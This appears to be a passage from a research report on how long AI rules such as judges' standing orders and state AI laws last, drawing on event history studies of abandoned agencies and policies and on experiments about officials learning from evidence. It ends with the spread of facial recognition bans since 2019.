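Those invested in an AI rule could include a state office with new staff, the firms that sell audits, and the regulated companies themselves. Whether a company's spending leads it to defend a rule depends on the kind of spending. A company that paid once to redesign its software would not recover that money if the rule were repealed, and it may want its rivals to bear the same cost. A company that must pay for a new audit every year would save money as soon as the rule was repealed, however much it had already spent.

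### Six predictions

This work and the theories of diffusion together imply that an AI rule will end sooner under six conditions. Each can be tested with public records.

1. One actor can undo the rule alone. Every further person who must agree to a repeal is another chance for it to fail. The test is to compare rules on the same subject from the same years, such as judges' own standing orders and the local rules that whole districts adopted. The yearly hazard should be higher for the standing orders. Because judges can withdraw orders without notice, the count needs archived copies of their web pages.

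2. The rule is not yet in force. Nobody has invested in it, and companies can still avoid the whole cost of complying. Among laws with a delayed start, the monthly hazard should be higher before the start date than after it. But legislators may choose long delays for laws they already doubt, in which case the delay would be a sign of weak support and not a cause of repeal. Laws that simply took a state's standard start date are a useful comparison.

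3. The rule's costs fall on organised groups and its benefits are spread thin. Fernandez and Rodrik describe this as the usual account of lobbying: when each person has little at stake, most leave the work to others. Rules that a trade association or police department opposed, and that no organised group defended, should end first. The lists of supporters and opponents must come from the time of adoption, because opponents turn up at almost every repeal.

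4. The rule repeats a duty that already exists. Defenders then cannot point to much that repeal would take away, and nobody has to design a replacement. The test is to check whether another rule already required the same conduct on the day of adoption, then compare the survival of rules that did and did not add a duty. A redundant rule also annoys few people, however, so it might survive through neglect.

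5. The adopter copied the rule without evidence of results. Stone (2017), in *The Transfer of Policy Failure*, cites work by Dolowitz and Marsh on why borrowed policies fail: the borrower knew too little about how the policy worked, took only part of it, or put it in an unsuitable setting. Copied rules may also be fragile because they rest on little information. To test this, sort rules by whether the record at adoption mentions results elsewhere, and see which ones end after the first public report of failure. Stone's counterexample is performance pay for civil servants, which governments kept adopting although studies of the US federal government had judged it largely unsuccessful.

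6. The governing coalition or the adopter's competitive position changes. DeLeon's work on ideology supports the part about coalitions, as does *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), which found that US agencies were less likely to end when different parties controlled the branches of government. Endings should cluster soon after an election, a new judge's appointment or a rival's move. The test must include the changes of power after which nothing ended, or the clustering will look stronger than it is.

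The prediction about copying has the weakest support, because failure often goes unmeasured and officials often ignore it when it is measured. The predictions about investment and changes in power are better supported.

Several of these conditions often hold for the same rule. A judge acting alone can withdraw a standing order, and the order may both repeat an existing duty and borrow its text from a colleague. If such orders end quickly, any of the three could be the reason. Comparing standing orders with each other helps identify which one. A judge can withdraw an order that requires lawyers to check AI-drafted text as easily as one that bans AI from filings, but only the ban gives lawyers a new duty. If both kinds end at the same rate, repeating an existing duty probably isn't the reason.

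### Two readings of symbolic rules

Symbolic politics yields no single prediction about whether a rule will last. Lawmakers can easily keep a rule they adopted for show, since it binds nobody and a vote to repeal it might look like indifference to the problem. They can also easily drop it, because they received the credit when they passed it, nobody has invested in it, and no agency will defend it.

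Researchers can use enforcement records to test whether symbolic rules are easy to keep or easy to drop. Lenschow et al. (2020), writing on European Union environmental policy, advise scholars to watch implementing measures and patterns of enforcement, since these can reveal policy shifts that are otherwise hard to see. For AI rules, the useful records are those of investigations, penalties, budgets and staff from before any repeal. Symbolic rules are easy to keep if unenforced rules stay on the books for years, and easy to drop if unenforced rules end at least as often as enforced ones.

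The timing also matters, because a rule that ends just as enforcement approaches was easy to keep only while it had no effect. Counting repeals without considering enforcement would mean classing such a rule as an ordinary failure, and classing a rule that stayed in place but was never enforced as a success.

A rule may lead to no penalties because everyone obeys it or because no one enforces it. Researchers can tell which by looking at known violations. If a court with a certification rule finds fake citations in a brief whose lawyer never filed the certificate, and does nothing about the missing certificate, the rule is probably symbolic.

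## Statistical studies of abandoned policies

Older policies offer a better test of these predictions than AI rules do, because more of them have had time to end. Researchers have studied the ends of government agencies, presidential orders, state welfare policies and business decisions, such as a radio station's choice of strategy. Many of these studies use event history analysis, which follows each case from its start until it ends or the study stops.

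### Hazard, survival and censoring

A study of this kind uses a table with one row for each year that each rule was in force. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) has 23 rows for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 until it closed in 1995. Each row shows whether the rule or agency ended that year, along with conditions such as which party held the presidency. Using a row for each year, rather than one for each rule, lets the table record conditions that change during a rule's life.

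The hazard in these tables is the share of the rules still in force that end in a given year. A rule's chance of surviving several years is the product of its chances of getting through each one:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Here h₁ is the hazard in the rule's first year, h₂ the hazard in its second, and so on. If the hazard were 5 percent every year, the rule's chance of surviving five years would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

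Researchers often report how much a condition multiplies the odds that a rule ends. A yearly hazard of 5 percent means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, and 77 percent of rules survive five years. If a failure in another state triples those odds to 0.158, the hazard becomes 0.158 / 1.158, or 13.6 percent, and only 48 percent of rules survive five years. Other researchers report how much a condition multiplies the hazard itself. Tripling the hazard would give 15 percent and leave 44 percent of rules after five years, so a reader has to check which kind of figure a study uses.

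Most studies end while some rules are still in force, so researchers don't know how long those rules will last. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out would make rules look too short-lived, because only rules that had already ended would remain in the data. Counting them as permanent would overstate how long rules last. Event history analysis includes each censored rule for the years in which researchers could observe it, then drops it from the count.

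Suppose courts issue ten orders at the start of each year from 2024 to 2026, and the study stops at the end of 2026. Six of the thirty orders end in that time.

| Year of an order's life | Orders observed in that year | Endings | Hazard | Share surviving to the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 3 | 10% | 90% |
| Second | 18 | 2 | 11.1% | 80% |
| Third | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 70% |

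Of the 30 orders, 24 (80 percent) are still in force, but most of those 24 are less than three years old. A better estimate, which accounts for this, is that 70 percent of orders stay in force for at least three years. The third-year figure depends on only eight orders, and if one more of them had ended, the estimate would fall to 60 percent.

The method assumes that censored rules face the same risks as other rules of the same age. That could be wrong for AI orders if judges who wrote them in 2026 had learned from the faults of earlier ones. Many models also assume that every case will eventually end. Lewis doubted this for some agencies and, as a check, reran the analysis as if the surviving agencies had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of fixed characteristics, such as whether Congress created the agency, became smaller but remained statistically significant.

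### Agencies and programmes after a change of power

Lewis used the federal government's manual to list 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies and research institutes. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article. In Kaufman's sample of 421 mostly durable organisations, only 27 had ended.

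Lewis's data contain 6,550 yearly agency records and 251 endings, an average hazard of 3.8 percent a year. If that hazard were constant, about 68 percent of agencies would survive ten years.

Many of these endings did not stop the agencies' work. An agency counts as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions while the rest continued elsewhere. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Colorado's replacement of its AI act is a similar ending.

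Lewis then estimated how various conditions affected the hazard, using a Cox model, which does not require the researcher to assume how the hazard changes with age. When the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation, the hazard was about 67 percent higher. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. A new majority in the House of Representatives had no clear effect on its own. The hazard was highest when one party had controlled the whole government at the agency's creation and the other party now did. Lewis calculates that this raised the hazard by 236 percent, and that such agencies were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

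Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those the executive branch created on its own. This supports the prediction that rules last longer when more people must agree to undo them. The comparison is imperfect because Congress may write statutes for the kinds of work that both parties want done, and that broad support could explain both why the agencies have statutes and why they last longer.

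Evidence of failure may still have mattered alongside party control, but Lewis argues that politicians read it according to their party. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigators found problems with the loans of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties accepted this, but Democrats in Congress mainly wanted to reorganise the agency, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

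Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied programmes instead of agencies. They followed every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003, and separated those that ended from those that Congress merged or restructured. Both outcomes were common. Congress was most likely to end, change or cut a programme when its partisan make-up differed sharply from that of the Congress that had created the programme. They also tracked spending, so they could identify programmes that shrank without ending, which was not possible with Lewis's yes-or-no measure.

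The agreement between the two studies is fairly strong evidence that changes of power matter for public bodies and programmes. But both cover the US federal government, where two parties disagree about how large government should be. The parties have no such disagreement about a judge's instruction to check citations, so a change of president or governor should have little effect on it. State AI laws are closer to the programmes in these studies.

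Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argue that later legislators are more likely to change complex laws, whose effects were uncertain at the start, and laws that divided the legislature when it passed them. Broad AI laws are complex in this sense because they regulate uses of a technology that changes from year to year.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), which also covers US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, reports that an agency's risk of being ended does not move in one direction as it ages. The political scientist Anthony Downs had written in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. In the study's mathematical model, politicians don't end an agency until they have learned enough about it to want it gone, so a new agency is fairly safe for a while. If AI rules follow the same pattern, a low number of withdrawals in their first years is weak evidence that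 they will last. The model also predicts that politicians are least likely to end agencies when money is short, provided that closing them is expensive. Most AI rules cost little to withdraw, so this prediction probably doesn't apply to them.

British evidence points even more clearly to politics. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied how long UK executive agencies, which deliver public services at some distance from ministers, survived between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers sought to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when media attention was heavy. Agencies that did poorly against their targets were no more likely to end than others, and the bodies that replaced agencies performed no better than the agencies had.

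That finding does not rule out learning, since targets may be a poor measure of what ministers or the public cared about. But it shows that officials can have performance figures for an agency and not use them when deciding whether to close it. If the same is true of AI rules, publishing better data on their effects might not change which ones survive.

### Orders that one person can revoke

A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without asking Congress, much as a judge can withdraw a standing order alone. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) develops a theory of how long executive orders last, based partly on characteristics an order has when it is signed.

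Presidents have left about 75 percent of all executive orders unrevoked, although each president could have ended any order in force with a signature. Rules that are easy to withdraw therefore aren't necessarily withdrawn at a high rate, because someone also has to want a rule gone and spend time withdrawing it.

Some executive orders survive because revoking them would achieve little. A president cannot make declassified information secret again, or easily take back land that the government has given away. Other orders have effects only while they are in force. In 1984 Ronald Reagan's administration barred US aid to foreign organisations that provided or promoted abortions, and each time the presidency has changed parties since, the new president has reversed the existing policy. AI standing orders also have little effect once they end, but new judges have not promised voters to repeal them,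 so judges lack the motive that led presidents to change the abortion policy so often.

Executive orders also show how misleading a count of ended policies can be. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders that the White House described as "obsolete or inactive". That single action accounts for about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's data, and the study's main effects weaken when it is excluded. The orders were not necessarily mistakes, and Reagan may not have objected to most of them. A court that cleans up its website could similarly create a misleading spike in withdrawn AI orders.

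### When a policy fails in another state

Most evidence that officials learn from failure comes from American welfare policy. In August 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a law that ended poor families' entitlement to cash assistance and made the benefits temporary. Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann (2018) call it the most important US welfare reform since the New Deal. States then tried many policies for getting welfare recipients into work, some of which they later abandoned.

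Volden studied these welfare-to-work policies in all 50 states from 1997 to 2002, using pairs of states as the unit of analysis. When both states in a pair had the same policy, Volden tested whether one was more likely to drop it if it had failed in the other. This is event history analysis in which each row also includes what happened in the other state of the pair.

A policy counted as a failure if too few welfare recipients found work, or if the number of people on welfare or the state's overall poverty rate did not fall enough. States were much more likely to abandon a policy after it had failed elsewhere by these measures.

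States learned more from states with similar politics. States more than 70 points apart on a scale of ideology were far less likely to learn from each other, according to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, a summary from Volden's university. For example, conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies had failed in liberal states. Legislators may distrust results from the other side or not pay attention to them.

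The summary also contrasts legislatures that paid members almost $100,000 a year with citizen legislatures, which paid less than $10,000 and whose members usually had other jobs. The better-paid legislatures were more likely to abandon failing policies early. Volden says in the summary that states learn from one another's failures "only if they have highly professional state legislatures", but the article's abstract describes such learning only as more common there. The weaker claim is more plausible, since a part-time legislature can still hear about a failure from its agencies or from lobbyists.

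Studies that analyze pairs of states can count one decision many times. Fifty states make 2,450 ordered pairs, because each state can learn from each of the other 49. If a state drops a policy once, that decision can appear in as many as 49 rows of the data, one for each other state that has the same policy. Researchers have to adjust their estimates of uncertainty for this, or the evidence will look much stronger than it is.

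Boehmke (2009) pointed out another difficulty in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, which is that states all moving towards the same policy can look as if they are copying one another in data on pairs of states. Researchers can reduce this problem by including only pairs in which copying was possible. Volden's question already limits the pairs in this way, since a state can abandon a policy in response to another's failure only if both have the policy.

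Shared circumstances are harder to deal with. If a recession raised poverty in two similar states, both states' policies would appear to fail. One state might drop its policy because of its own figures, but in the data its decision would follow a failure in the other state. A researcher can control for each state's own results, but only as well as those results are measured. Similarly, courts in several states might withdraw AI orders in the same month because the same group of lawyers had complained to all of them.

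Volden's findings seem to conflict with those of James and colleagues, who found that performance made no difference. The different settings may explain much of the conflict. In the late 1990s, American states were all trying variations on a new welfare programme and could compare the results using common statistics. British ministers were deciding whether to keep agencies with established jobs, and a reorganisation could help a minister's reputation however well the agency had performed. Early AI rules are as new as the welfare experiments were, which should make it easier for governments to learn from results, but the lack of shared statistics should make it harder.

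### Whether copied decisions last

None of this directly tests whether a rule that officials copied ends sooner than one they adopted for other reasons. The closest test is *Fool's Gold* (Rao, Greve and Davis, 2001), which examined how Wall Street analysts chose companies to cover, meaning to publish regular forecasts and recommendations about their shares. Analysts have limited time and cannot know beforehand which companies will do well, so they are tempted to follow other analysts, a form of influence that psychologists call social proof.

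Stock analysts were more likely to start covering a company when others had recently done so. Those who followed their peers tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were more likely to drop it later. This fits the theory of informational cascades, which predicts that copied decisions are easily reversed.

Bad timing could also explain the pattern. Analysts may crowd into a company when its prospects look best, and prospects that look unusually good tend to become more ordinary afterwards. Followers would then be disappointed more often than early arrivals. Copying and bad timing are hard to separate because analysts who follow others also arrive after them.

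Analysts also find out sooner than judges and legislators when they were wrong, because companies publish their profits every few months and anyone can compare them with a forecast. An analyst can easily drop a company, and a judge can withdraw an order about as easily, but there is no quarterly report on whether the order prevented any false citations. If copied decisions are short-lived because their results disappoint people, they should be short-lived mainly where results are visible. The study therefore supports the prediction about copying, but for AI rules it does so only where people can see the results.

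Abandonment can itself spread by example. Greve (1995), in *Jumping Ship*, argued that organisations look to others in their industry because they cannot be sure how well their present strategy or the alternatives will perform. When a similar organisation drops the same strategy, managers may take this as a sign that the strategy has no future, even if their own results are acceptable. Greve called this contagion and expected it to be strongest between organisations that can easily observe each other.

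Greve tested the idea on radio stations and found that the abandonment of a strategy spread through each station's reference group, the organisations it compared itself with. One important route was between stations in different cities with the same corporate owner. These stations do not compete for listeners, so one can learn from another's decision without being threatened by it.

Corporate links could also have a simpler effect, because an owner can tell several stations to change strategy. That would be coercion in the terms used here, but the dates of the changes would look like contagion. The same ambiguity arises when several judges of one court withdraw their AI orders in the same month. They may have followed a respected colleague, or the court may have adopted a local rule that made their own orders unnecessary.

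If officials learn from failure, as in Volden's account, withdrawals of AI rules should follow reports of poor results. If abandonment is contagious, as in Greve's, withdrawals should follow other withdrawals, even unexplained ones, and should be most common among bodies that watch one another closely. Researchers could test the two accounts by recording both kinds of event in each row of the data and checking which better predicts the next withdrawal.

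### What the data leave out

An event history needs an end date for each case, which can be hard to choose. Younkin's *Complicating Abandonment* treats abandonment as a process in which an organisation's commitment to a practice can rise and fall over time, and uses the term decommitment to distinguish ways of giving it up. If a judge stopped asking for AI certificates in 2025 but did not delete the order until 2027, a yes-or-no measure would treat the rule as fully active for those two years. A company might also rewrite a safety promise in stages, each too small to count as an ending, so that the data show no ending.

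Studies also need to treat different kinds of ending separately. Suppose a researcher is measuring how often legislators repeal their own AI laws, and a court strikes one down after a year. The usual solution is to treat that law as censored, leaving it out of the data from the day of the ruling, because nobody will know whether legislators would have repealed it. This is reasonable if the law was no more likely to be repealed than others. If critics had both sued and lobbied against it, repeal was probably more likely, and censoring the law makes repeal look rarer than it would have been.

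These studies mostly lack data on motives. Lewis's data include who created each agency and which party later held power, but not why its founders wanted it. A researcher who finds that laws end after elections cannot tell from the dates whether the new majority had evidence against the laws, opposed them in principle or wanted to please a donor. Records of debates can help, though legislators may prefer to give reasons that sound respectable.

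These policies were also not assigned at random. Agencies that faced an opposing president differed in other ways from those that did not, and states with professional legislatures are also likely to be large and rich. Researchers can control for the differences they measure, but the result is still a correlation. Volden's result is more convincing than most because the theory predicts that a policy will fail in one state before a similar state abandons it, and many alternative explanations would not predict that order as clearly.

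### Why young rules provide weak tests

The precision of an event history study depends mainly on how many rules ended, not on how many it covers. To compare two groups of equal size, a common formula for the number of endings needed is 31.4 / (ln r)², where r is the ratio between the groups' hazards and ln is the natural logarithm. This number gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of finding one where none exists.

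By the formula, a study needs about 66 endings to detect a difference when one group's hazard is twice the other's. In Lewis's study, the hazard rose by 67 percent under an opposing president, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 120 endings. Lewis had 251 endings over half a century.

Suppose half the AI rules in a set have a 5 percent chance of ending each year and the other half have a 10 percent chance. After two years, 9.75 percent of the first group and 19 percent of the second would have ended. A researcher would need about 460 rules to observe 66 endings in two years, or about 210 rules to observe that many in five.

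Judges may have issued enough AI orders for such a study, if researchers can find out which orders ended. The other groups are much smaller. With the two dozen or so facial recognition laws of 2019 to 2021 and the same hazards, a researcher could expect about eight endings in five years. With so few, a study could reliably detect a difference between two sets of laws only if one set's hazard were at least seven times the other's. If it found no effect of police opposition, for example, that would be very weak evidence that police opposition doesn't matter.

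Laws can also have a high risk of ending even when none has ended so far. If 20 state AI laws all survive their first year, the chance that a law ends in a given year could still be as high as 14 percent, since all 20 would survive at that rate about one time in 20. At 14 percent a year, fewer than half of the laws would last five years.

More orders will end over time, but the effect of an order's age will still be hard to separate from the effect of the calendar year. Judges issued nearly all their AI orders from 2023 onwards, so the orders are close in age. If many end in 2027, it may be because orders tend to fail at about four years old or because of something that happened that year, such as a new national rule. Lewis could separate the two effects more easily because the agencies in that study began in many different years. For AI rules, researchers will have to compare orders of different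 ages in the same year and orders of the same age in different years, which divides an already small number of endings into smaller groups.

The evidence is weaker still when several policies end for the same reason. When Florida's Supreme Court took away the lower courts' power to impose their own AI disclosure rules, that one decision could have ended any number of local orders. Counting each of them as separate evidence that AI orders fail would repeat the mistake of counting Reagan's 1986 signature more than 360 times.

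## Experiments on whether officials learn from evidence

The statistical studies of abandoned policies could show only correlations. Experiments can test cause and effect, because researchers choose by lottery which officials receive evidence and compare them with the rest. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

### Party and interest in another city's policy

Volden found that conservative states responded little when a policy failed in a liberal state. Ideology may have led their officials to ignore the failure, or the two kinds of state may have had different problems. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2015) tested the role of ideology with experiments inside surveys of American local officials. The officials read about a policy that another city had tried, on zoning in one experiment and on home foreclosures in the other, and said whether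 they wanted to learn more. The researchers randomly varied the descriptions, so that some stressed that the policy had worked and some that members of the official's own party had adopted it.

Officials ideologically inclined to oppose a policy were less willing to learn about it, but either kind of description could overcome their reluctance. Officials sympathetic to the policy were less willing to learn from cities run by the other party.

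A description that stresses a policy's success appeals to learning. One that stresses adoption by the reader's own party looks like an appeal to emulation, but it could also help the reader learn, because a policy that suits one Republican mayor is more likely to serve the aims of another. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Requests for more information are also a weak outcome measure, because an official can make one out of curiosity and never propose anything.

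### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured both beliefs and policy in two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have wide power over local policy, so a mayor who changes their mind can often act on it.

In the beliefs experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered each official the result of a randomly chosen study of such a programme, from Colombia, Jamaica, Michigan or the United States as a whole. Officials gave up lottery tickets worth an average of about $36 to see a result.

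After seeing the study's estimate, the officials moved their own about 31 percent of the way toward it. An official who had expected a gain of 20 points and read that the study found 10 would typically have revised the estimate to about 17. Roughly a quarter of the participants did not change their estimates.

Officials gave bad news about as much weight as good. They moved their estimates 31 percent of the way toward the study's result when it was worse than they expected and 33 percent when it was better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hjort and colleagues also found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their earlier views, but they note that Vivalt and Coville's study of policymakers had found a stronger response to good news. The Brazilian officials were also judging programmes in other places, which they had no reason to defend.

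Officials paid too little attention to the size of a study. The Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under Bayes' rule, with some simplifying assumptions, officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. If judges read evidence about AI orders in the same way, an anecdote from one courthouse could count for nearly as much as a national survey.

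The policy experiment took place at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 municipalities and invited their mayors to a 45-minute session. A presenter described studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such reminders.

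Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited municipalities with all the others. Comparing only the attendees with everyone else would have been misleading, because the 37.9 percent of invited mayors who attended were younger and better educated than the rest. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. They estimated that attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 percent, which implies a gap of about 4 points between the two full groups.

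The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The estimate is therefore uncertain, but other results support it. Mayors and finance staff gave similar answers, and both groups had more accurate beliefs about the letters than their counterparts in the uninvited municipalities. The session had no effect on the use of electronic procurement, which it did not cover.

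It is harder to tell whether the evidence itself changed policy. Hjort and colleagues concede that a plain recommendation, without any research evidence, might have worked as well. The mayors heard about the letters at an event run by their national association and involving researchers from well-known universities. If the hosts' reputation persuaded them, the result is closer to emulation than to learning.

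### What American cities did with their own trials

Mayors in Brazil heard about research done elsewhere, while *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined what American cities did with evidence they had produced themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, departments in 30 cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services. Most trials tested a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. Starting in 2021, the research team asked each department whether it had kept using a version from the trial. They also asked 118 researchers and practitioners to predict the answers.

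The departments had adopted a tested version from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 percent. The table gives a breakdown, with counts from the policy brief by DellaVigna and colleagues.

| Trials | Adopted | Share | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% | 47% |
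| New communication | 6 of 52 | 12% | 30% |
| Change to an existing communication | 14 of 21 | 67% | 41% |

Cities adopted versions that had not worked almost as often as versions that had, but there were too few trials to prove that evidence made no difference. Adoption was 5 percentage points higher after clearly successful trials than after the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about minus 15 to plus 26 points. Adoption also rose from 17 percent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent in the third with the largest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

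Whether the city already sent a similar letter mattered far more. The 55-point gap held up when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. The researchers attribute the gap to inertia. A department that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it and only has to change the words, while a department without one has to set up the whole process again after the trial. When asked what would help them adopt successful versions, city employees ranked attention from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

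These trials randomly assigned letters to residents, but whether a department already had a letter to change was not random, so the 55-point gap is a correlation. Departments may have cared more about the letters they were already sending.

Some practices in the trials ended without anyone having to decide against them. In the 52 trials with a new communication, the city sent the letter during the trial and, in most cases, sent nothing afterward. Inertia should affect a judge's AI order differently, because the order stays in force until someone removes it. But checking the certificates takes repeated work, which a busy court can easily neglect, so inertia could leave a rule on the books while its enforcement fades.

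### Experiments on AI policy

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment with about 7,300 American state legislators, nearly all of those in office. In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to send each legislator one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic facts about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

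Legislators who were emailed a story engaged 30 percent more than the control group, about the same as those who were emailed expert information. This fits the view that a publicised incident can move a legislature as much as a body of research. But the emails were about AI in general, not the results of any AI law, so the experiment measured interest in the subject rather than learning from a policy's effects.

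Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were significantly more likely to engage. Perhaps those who had already legislated knew more, or perhaps officials look for information while deciding on a rule and pay less attention once they have one. If the second explanation is right, evidence would be less useful for ending rules than for adopting them.

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to workshops on AI. The workshops affected the officials' willingness to adopt the technology and the money they allocated to digitisation. A separate lottery exposed some officials to activism about fairness in AI, which reduced both. *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), the plan registered beforehand, proposed a lottery for books to separate the effect of training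 from the effect of wanting it. The experiment shows that officials' views on AI can move in either direction after they receive new material. Neither the workshops nor the activism tested whether a rule had worked.

Party may come to matter more for AI than it did in 2021. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Democrats supported regulation more strongly than Republicans. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Schiff, 2025) describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines whether it will stay that way. If it does not, the reluctance Butler and colleagues measured would apply to reports from other states about AI laws, and officials would hear most readily about failures in places run by their own party.

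### When officials have already chosen a policy

An official deciding whether to drop a rule is usually judging something that they or their colleagues chose. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments closer to that situation, with sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one task, 382 politicians voted on whether to extend a small loan programme, and the researchers varied the description to test the effect of sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. Politicians were more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep investing in something that had already cost money. In another task, they were also more inclined than citizens to stick with whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo.

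Sheffer and Loewen, in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, suggest that elected officials may be slower to abandon a course even when new information should make them hesitate. That does not necessarily contradict the Brazilian finding that officials accept bad news, since people may judge other people's programmes fairly but not their own. However, the politicians in Sheffer and Loewen's study were considering an imaginary loan programme and had no supporters to disappoint.

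Officials who accept that a policy has failed can also come to want less evidence. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes a large trial showing that a widely used programme did not work. Policymakers had been too optimistic about the programme. When they saw the result, they lowered their opinion of it but also became less interested in running experiments. Bad news about one AI rule might similarly discourage officials from testing others.

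Evidence may also fail to end a policy because officials want several things from it. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) reports a trial of ways to encourage walking among 808 people in Japan. Paying people added about 1,000 steps a day, while charitable rewards had no effect. In a survey of 2,400 local officials and private employees, respondents greatly overestimated the effect of charitable rewards. When policymakers chose between hypothetical schemes, they valued other outcomes as well as extra steps, so correcting their estimate of the steps would not necessarily have changed their choice. A court might likewise keep a certification rule that does not reduce fake citations because the rule also reassures clients.

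*Scaling back an evaluated program*, from the research network J-PAL, describes partner organisations that scaled down, redesigned or gave up programmes after evaluations found them ineffective. These are selected cases and not an experiment, so they show that organisations sometimes act on bad results but not how often.

### What an experiment on repeal would need

The experiments suggest that officials respond to evidence when it concerns a simple measure, comes from a source they trust and fits a routine they already have. Support for these conditions is uneven. Hjort and colleagues chose a cheap policy and a trusted host, but did not run the session with a costly policy or an unknown host for comparison. The evidence about routines comes mainly from the American cities. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the evidence had persuaded a larger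 share of the municipalities already sending reminders, though they acknowledge that another model could explain the pattern.

For a rule in force, a scheduled review is the equivalent of an existing routine. An expiry date, for example, forces legislators to vote again. Without a scheduled review, an official who reads a report that the rule is working badly must first find time to reopen the question.

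None of these experiments tested whether evidence led officials to repeal rules already in force. They measured clicks, stated interest, beliefs, budgets, hypothetical votes or the adoption of something new. Judges' AI orders would suit such a test, because there are hundreds of them and each can be withdrawn by one person. Researchers could send a randomly chosen half of the judges a short report on whether such orders reduce fake citations, then check two years later which orders were still in force. If 10 percent of judges would have withdrawn their orders anyway and the report doubled that share, the study would need about 400 judges to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. It would need more if judges in the same court discussed the report, since the researchers would then have to assign whole courts instead of individuals. They would also need a credible result to put in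 the report, so somebody would first have to measure whether the orders work.

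## Bans on police use of facial recognition since 2019

American cities began banning police use of facial recognition in 2019, four years before the first judge's order on AI, so these bans have had the most time to be withdrawn. After its council lifted the ban, New Orleans collected figures on how police used the technology, which gave officials a chance to learn from the results.

### How the bans spread

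In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to ban all 53 city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, the airport and port were exempt, and businesses could still use the technology. On 27 June the council of Somerville, Massachusetts, also voted for a ban. Within a week, the National League of Cities' *Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) described both votes for local officials elsewhere and suggested milder options, such as a temporary halt. Oakland, Berkeley and the Boston suburb of Brookline also passed bans that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some cities and states ban facial recognition technology*.

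Campaign groups helped write the rules. Biometric Update's *Somerville second U.S. city to ban public biometric facial recognition* reports that the ban's sponsor worked with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, offers a model bill alongside its list of existing bans. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), compares local ordinances. Those of San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley all combine the ban with reports on surveillance technology, written policies for its use and approval by elected officials. The similarity is consistent with emulation, but the cities may instead have taken their text from the same campaigners.

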